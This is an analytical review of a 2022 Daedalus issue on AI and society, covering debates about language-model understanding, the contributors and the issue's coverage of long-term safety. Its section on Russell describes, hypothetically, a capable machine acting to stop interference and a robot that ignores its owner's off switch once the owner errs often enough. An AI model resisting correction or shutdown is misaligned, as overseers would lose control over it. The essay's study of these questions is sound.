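Scholars also cited the issue in the dispute over whether language models understand language, which the LaMDA affair had brought to the public. In a survey of language researchers, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe* (2022), 51 percent agreed that language models can understand language, including 61 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Europe. Respondents were told to use whatever definition of "understand" they preferred, so some may have been disagreeing about what the word means.

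Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, distinguishes three definitions of understanding. The first requires a link between words and what they describe, and people often assume that only humans have it. Moore cites the linguist Emily Bender, the computational linguist Alexander Koller and the philosopher John Searle for this view. Under the second, a system understands if it reliably responds as a person would, whatever happens inside it. Moore's examples are the *Dædalus* essays by Manning and Agüera y Arcas and works by Turing and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Moore prefers the third, under which a system understands if it forms an internal representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended. By this definition, someone who blurts out a correct answer without thinking has not understood the question.

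An imaginary table that lists a sensible reply to every possible input shows the difference. It would satisfy the second definition but have nothing resembling a person's grasp of the conversation. Moore therefore wants researchers to examine the insides of models as well as their answers.

Moore cites the two *Dædalus* essays in a single sentence, saying that both writers imply models will close the gap with humans "soon enough". This describes Agüera y Arcas better than Manning. Agüera y Arcas had predicted something close to that, at least as many people would see it. In the abstract of *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, Manning (2022) claimed only that the models showed "the first inklings" of a more general AI. Moore also thanks Agüera y Arcas for conversations about the paper, so the citation may owe as much to personal contact as to the journal.

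Moore extrapolated from Google's PaLM model that perfect scores on a range of English tasks would take about a hundred times as much computing power and cost $1 billion, which he thought infeasible. That part of his case has weakened, because the largest AI companies can now afford it. His point about representations still stands, because we can't tell from better scores whether scores are the right evidence.

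A search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that still uses Manning and Agüera y Arcas in this way, although the dispute continues. The Spanish-language *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) says it is controversial whether language models understand at all, and cites Bender and colleagues for the sceptical side. It retells Bender's story of a person who knows no Thai and is locked in a library of Thai books. With unlimited time, the person might learn to produce plausible replies from the patterns in the books, but would still not understand the language.

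Gonçalves takes a view closer to Manning's, writing that machines have mastered human language by deriving meaning from patterns of use. He cites Brynjolfsson's *Dædalus* essay to attack it, but doesn't cite Manning's for this point. By 2025 the success of chatbots was probably better evidence for this view than any essay written before ChatGPT.

### Policy bodies and public roles

The policy organisations that took up the Turing Trap used it mainly to frame a discussion. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a webinar under the essay's title on 2 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT's release, in which the economist Anton Korinek interviewed Brynjolfsson. Brookings then commissioned the reply from Agrawal and colleagues and published it as *The Turing Transformation* (2023), with a link to the *Dædalus* PDF, four months before the National Bureau of Economic Research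 issued its version. In rejecting Brynjolfsson's argument, *The Turing Transformation* also recommends that policymakers look at AI's outcomes, not at whether it automates human tasks.

*Stanford's Workshop on AI*, from the US foundation Markle, describes a workshop called "Avoiding the Turing Trap 2" and lists both Brynjolfsson's essay and the whole *Dædalus* issue as further reading. The workshop took its theme from the essay. The mention of the issue is brief, but it is one of the few outside the Academy that point readers to the whole collection. The workshop took place at Stanford, where Brynjolfsson directs the Digital Economy Lab, so its name is weak evidence of his influence elsewhere. Its call for government, industry, civil society and universities to work together on regulation is too general to trace to any essay.

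Web searches turned up no government or international report that bases a recommendation on the issue. This is weak evidence that none exists, because web searches are poor at finding entries in the reference lists of long reports. The National Academies' 2025 report on AI and work is an obvious place to look, but Brynjolfsson, who wrote one of the essays, co-chaired the committee behind it, so a citation there would partly be self-citation.

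Several contributors later advised governments. Manyika co-chaired the United Nations Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which delivered its final report in 2024. Li and Cuéllar were two of the three leaders of a California working group on the most capable AI models, which reported in 2025. These appointments don't show that anyone acted on the *Dædalus* essays, because all three contributors were already prominent. Li was one of the best-known researchers in computer vision, Cuéllar had sat on California's Supreme Court, and Manyika had spent decades advising companies and governments. The journal probably invited them for much the same reasons that governments did. Evidence of influence would have to come from the reports themselves, such as a citation of an essay or a distinctive proposal that first appeared in the issue.

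## Who wrote the issue and how much it said about long-term safety

Only one of the 25 essays, Russell's, is mainly about how people could keep control of AI much more capable than today's. Whether that was too little depends partly on the issue's purpose and on whom Manyika invited, since each author wrote about what they knew.

### The 30 authors

| Main post in spring 2022 | Authors |
|---|---|
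| Universities (22) | Brynjolfsson, Carter, Choi, Coyle, Dwork, Elam, Gal, Grosz, Huq, Katyal, Krishna, Li, Manning, Margetts, Minow, Rus, Russell, Shadbolt, Spence, Tasioulas, Tyson, Zysman |
| Companies developing AI (5) | Agüera y Arcas and Dean (Google), Gabriel (DeepMind), Murati (OpenAI), Scott (Microsoft) |
| Other organisations (3) | Cuéllar (the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank), Rees (a philosophy programme), Schmidt (his own philanthropic venture) |

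A person with two posts counts once, under their main job. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) gave his posts as senior vice president at Google and fellow of a Stanford institute, so he counts under Google. Former officials count under the jobs they held in 2022, so Carter, the former defense secretary, counts under Harvard. Three others had held senior public positions: Cuéllar as a judge, Tyson as President Clinton's chief economic adviser, and Schmidt as co-chair of a US commission on AI and national security.

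The five company employees wrote a fifth of the essays and a fifth of the pages. Three of them worked for Google or for DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned. Manyika, who had also recently joined Google, listed a research fellowship at DeepMind in his author note. Schmidt had run Google for a decade, so counting past employers would make Google's presence larger.

No author's main job was at a trade union, a civil rights group or a consumer organisation. Twenty-four of the 30 worked in the United States, five in Britain and one, Gal, in Israel, so none worked in China, the European Union, India, Africa or Latin America. Manyika did talk to a wider group, including Mary Kay Henry, who then led one of the largest American unions, and Paul Tighe, a Vatican bishop. He thanks both in his acknowledgements, but neither wrote an essay.

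Manyika told Struntz that he wanted people "at the frontier in their respective fields" with diverse views, and that he kept to topics closely tied to AI so that the issue would not become about technology in general. Many who accepted were already members of the Academy. This is a sensible way to find experts, but it favours senior people at rich institutions and is unlikely to include people who know about AI because a computer program cut their benefits.

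In 2022 Manyika wrote that the issue's themes were "colored by my own involvement with AI". By 2026 he led research teams at Google, and he was blunter about his involvement in the introduction to the science issue, saying of both volumes, "I am not a bystander".

### Objections to the line-up, and dissent within it

A limited search found no published criticism of the choice of authors. An obvious objection is that companies that sell AI have a financial interest in how the public and regulators see it, and their employees decide which outputs to print. Readers in April 2022 saw selected passages from LaMDA but had no way to find out how often it produced nonsense.

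There was also a case for including industry authors. A few companies owned the largest language models, and most outside researchers could not examine them closely. Without Murati and Agüera y Arcas, the issue would have described some of its most important subjects second-hand. The case is stronger now that most frontier AI research takes place in the private sector, as Manyika reported in 2026, but this growing concentration also makes independent critics more necessary.

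The bigger problem with the list of contributors is who is missing from it. Manyika's introduction cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru on how AI can worsen discrimination and the linguist Emily Bender on why language models understand nothing, but neither has an essay in the issue. Gebru had left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper, written with Bender, about the risks of large language models. The issue includes some scepticism about the models, as when Russell calls their understanding of language "brittle and often parrot-like", but nobody makes Bender's case at length.

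Several contributors criticized the industry's influence anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) wrote that big technology companies had helped narrow "AI ethics" to something that would not threaten their commercial ambitions. In *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, Dwork and Minow (2022) attributed some of the public's distrust to a "divergence of interests between those affected and those designing the tools", and wanted a broader range of people involved in decisions.

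Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, turned this complaint into a legal argument. She started from a footnote in a 1938 US Supreme Court decision. It suggests that judges should usually defer to legislatures on economic regulation, but should look harder at laws that hurt minorities whom prejudice prevents from defending themselves through politics. Katyal saw a similar failure in AI, where developers train systems on data that leave minorities out, governments buy those systems, and the people subject to the systems' decisions have no say and often get no explanation.

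Katyal's clearest example is a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. A contractor's secret algorithm cut her Medicaid funding from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. She sued, and the court agreed that her right to due process was at risk because the contractor would not say which factors the algorithm used. Katyal wanted a kind of judicial review for AI, in which outsiders could recommend against a system that reflects unequal opportunity.

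Elam (2022), in *Signs Taken for Wonders*, objected to the idea of expertise itself. Two AI scholars had advised artists and critics to learn more about the technology before judging it. Elam did not oppose this, but she asked why nobody expected engineers to study art, disability or race in return, and called the one-sided demand "a kind of subtle gatekeeping". One of her examples is a service that sells computer-generated portraits of people who do not exist. Customers choose a race from a short menu, as if race were a fixed property like eye colour. Elam argued that better software could not fix this because the mistake is cultural and political.

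She also disliked the word "safety", which she thought usually meant only avoiding harm or death, "a low bar indeed". She was concerned with fairness rather than loss of control, but her complaint shows that more essays on safety would not have pleased every critic.

These essays are good evidence that Manyika did not screen out dissent, but weaker evidence that the contributors were a broad group. Katyal was an associate dean at Berkeley, and Elam helped run the Stanford institute that had made Dean and Manyika fellows. The issue's critics of exclusion were also insiders, and the excluded people they wrote about did not contribute to it.

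### The essays by subject

The next table classifies each essay by the main subject of Manyika's summary. Page counts run from the first page of one essay to the first page of the next, as listed in the Dædalus table of contents, so they include endnotes.

| Main subject | Essays | Pages | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social effects, including ethics, law and security | 13 | 174 | 51% |
| How AI works and what it can do | 9 | 125 | 36% |
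| What AI suggests about minds and people | 2 | 30 | 9% |
| Keeping control of more capable AI | 1 | 15 | 4% |

Some of these placements are debatable. Gal and Grosz, for instance, wrote about both technical and ethical problems of mixing people with machines. Moving their essay would change the first two rows but not the last, because in his summaries Manyika describes only Russell's essay as mainly about control.

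Even the 4 percent figure is high, since about half of Russell's essay covers the history of AI and its possible benefits. But the count leaves out shorter passages elsewhere, such as Schmidt's on the dangers of military AI and Tasioulas's closing thoughts on AGI. Gabriel had already published on alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want or ought to want), but his *Dædalus* essay was about distributive justice.

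### Russell's proposal

Russell (2022) argued in *If We Succeed* that AI had followed a mistaken definition of intelligence from the start. Under what he called the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. This works for Go, where everyone agrees on what winning is. In the real world, people cannot write down everything they care about, so a capable machine will pursue an incomplete objective and may act early to stop anyone from interfering. The argument does not depend on the machine becoming conscious or inventing its own goals.

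Russell proposes that machines pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. The machine begins with a range of guesses about what a person wants, each with a probability, and revises them as it observes what the person does, says, asks for and forbids. Russell and his colleagues describe this mathematically as an "assistance game" between a human who knows the goal and a robot that does not. The robot's only task is to help achieve that goal.

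One result concerns the off switch. Suppose a robot has a plan whose value to its owner is U, which the robot does not know. If it acts at once, it can expect to deliver the average value, E[U]. If it switches itself off, it delivers zero. If it waits and lets the owner decide, the owner will stop the plan whenever U is negative, so the expected value is

E[max(U, 0)],

which is never less than either alternative.

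In an example with invented numbers, the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance that it does 10 worth of damage. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, because the owner blocks the plan if it is bad. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, because it is unsure about the plan. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by waiting.

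The simple version also assumes that the owner judges correctly. If the owner makes the wrong choice a fraction q of the time, waiting is worth only 6 − 10q in this example. Once q passes 40 percent, the robot would do better to ignore its owner. Russell acknowledged this kind of difficulty. He pointed out that a machine that assumed people always act rationally would watch someone lose at chess and conclude that they had wanted to lose. To learn from people, a machine needs a realistic model of how they make mistakes.

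Russell listed other unsolved problems. People's wishes conflict, and some people's wishes are evil. Preferences also change, so a machine has to know whether to serve the preferences a person has in 2022 or those the same person will have in 2035, and it might manipulate people into wanting things that are easy to supply. Even a complete technical solution would not stop a criminal from building an unsafe system, and Russell had little hope of enforcement, given the world's poor record against malicious software. People might also hand over so much to helpful machines that they forgot how to run their own civilisation.

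Russell's proposal is a good answer to one specific danger, a machine that resists correction because it is sure of its goal, but it was far from a working design for large language models. ChatGPT's training on human judgements differs from what he proposed. The usual method is to build a measure of what raters like and then train the model to score well on it. During that training, the measure works much like the fixed objective that Russell wanted to abandon. His proposal requires the machine to keep learning what people want while it is in use.

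Russell has kept to his main argument. An undated lecture abstract, University of Pittsburgh's *Stuart Russell, PhD*, repeats the call for AI that is "provably beneficial to humans" and rejects the idea that doom is inevitable. In 2026, though, Manyika reported that Russell favoured "oracle" systems, which answer questions without acting in the world, a more cautious design than a robot that helps around the house.

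### Tasioulas's objection

Tasioulas argued that a machine could learn exactly what people prefer and still do wrong. He was criticizing Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which he read as saying that the right action is whatever best satisfies human preferences. On that view, feeding a few Christians to the lions could be justified if enough bloodthirsty Roman spectators wanted it. He added that preferences may reflect prejudice, false information, or the low expectations of people who have long been oppressed. For Tasioulas, ethics includes asking what people ought to want, which cannot be determined from their preferences alone.

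He also doubted that there is always a best answer. Someone choosing between teaching and surgery may have several good options, none of which is best overall. And people care about how a decision is made as well as its result. A patient may not mind whether a doctor or a computer finds the cancer, so long as the diagnosis is right, but a defendant sentenced to prison by a machine loses something even if the sentence is fair, because no fellow citizen has taken responsibility for it.

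Russell's essay partly anticipates this by naming evil preferences and conflicts between people among its open problems, but he treats them as research questions to solve on the way to a beneficial machine. Tasioulas thinks they are ethical and political questions that citizens have to keep arguing about, and he is right that observing more behaviour would not answer them. His objection weakens the off-switch result much less. A machine that lets people stop it is useful under almost any theory of ethics, although someone must still decide who may switch it off.

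Russell quotes Aristotle as saying that we deliberate about means and not ends, and traces the standard model back to that thought. Ober and Tasioulas (2024) later presented Aristotle's ethics as the most compelling framework for dealing with AI in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*.

The two also disagreed about how much AGI mattered. Tasioulas doubted that it would arrive in the foreseeable future and thought attention to it often distracted people from the narrow systems already in use. The second point was reasonable in 2022, when those systems were already affecting job applicants and defendants. It is much weaker now because the systems in everyday use are general-purpose.

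### Whether one essay was enough

In his introduction, Manyika called alignment "a looming question" and noted that Alan Turing had raised the problem of control at the very beginning. He wrote that many leading researchers agreed on the need to prepare for powerful AGI, and warned that competition between companies and between countries could get in the way of safety. He described two camps on existential risk, one that thought the fears were overblown and another that thought the danger was a long way off but worth studying now. He left out the researchers who were already saying it might be close.

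The gaps he listed for Struntz only partly overlap with these counts. The list of authors supports his regret about countries outside the forefront of AI. He also listed AGI and the governance of AI, and he mentioned "safe and responsible development" but did not mention loss of control separately.

Manyika expresses more concern about long-term safety in the 2026 introduction, and does so more directly. He reports the view of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that giving AI the ability to pursue goals in the world is risky until researchers solve alignment. He adds that AI which improves itself faster than people can check it "could create unprecedented risks". But the journal gave the subject no more space than before. These passages are a small part of a long introduction, and none of the contributions he summarises is mainly about alignment.

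A limited search found no comments from AI safety researchers, in 2022 or since. The only outside response to Russell's essay it found was a June 2022 blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2022), who had also written about the Turing Trap.

Someone who believes that advanced AI could escape human control will think 15 pages out of 344 is far too few. Russell quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of the problem as perhaps "the essential task of our age". In Manyika's defence, he was editing an issue about society when AI was already affecting wages, court sentences and welfare payments. Even Russell did not think that general-purpose AI was near, and he repeated a 1977 guess of "five to 500 years", which he said still held. But he also thought the necessary breakthroughs were unpredictable, which is a reason to start work on safety early.

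One essay on long-term control is defensible for an issue titled "AI & Society." It is harder to excuse that none of the nine essays on how AI works is mainly about getting language models to do what their developers intend. That was a practical problem by early 2022, when OpenAI was already using human ratings to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Manyika had an OpenAI executive, Murati, among his authors, but she wrote about creativity.
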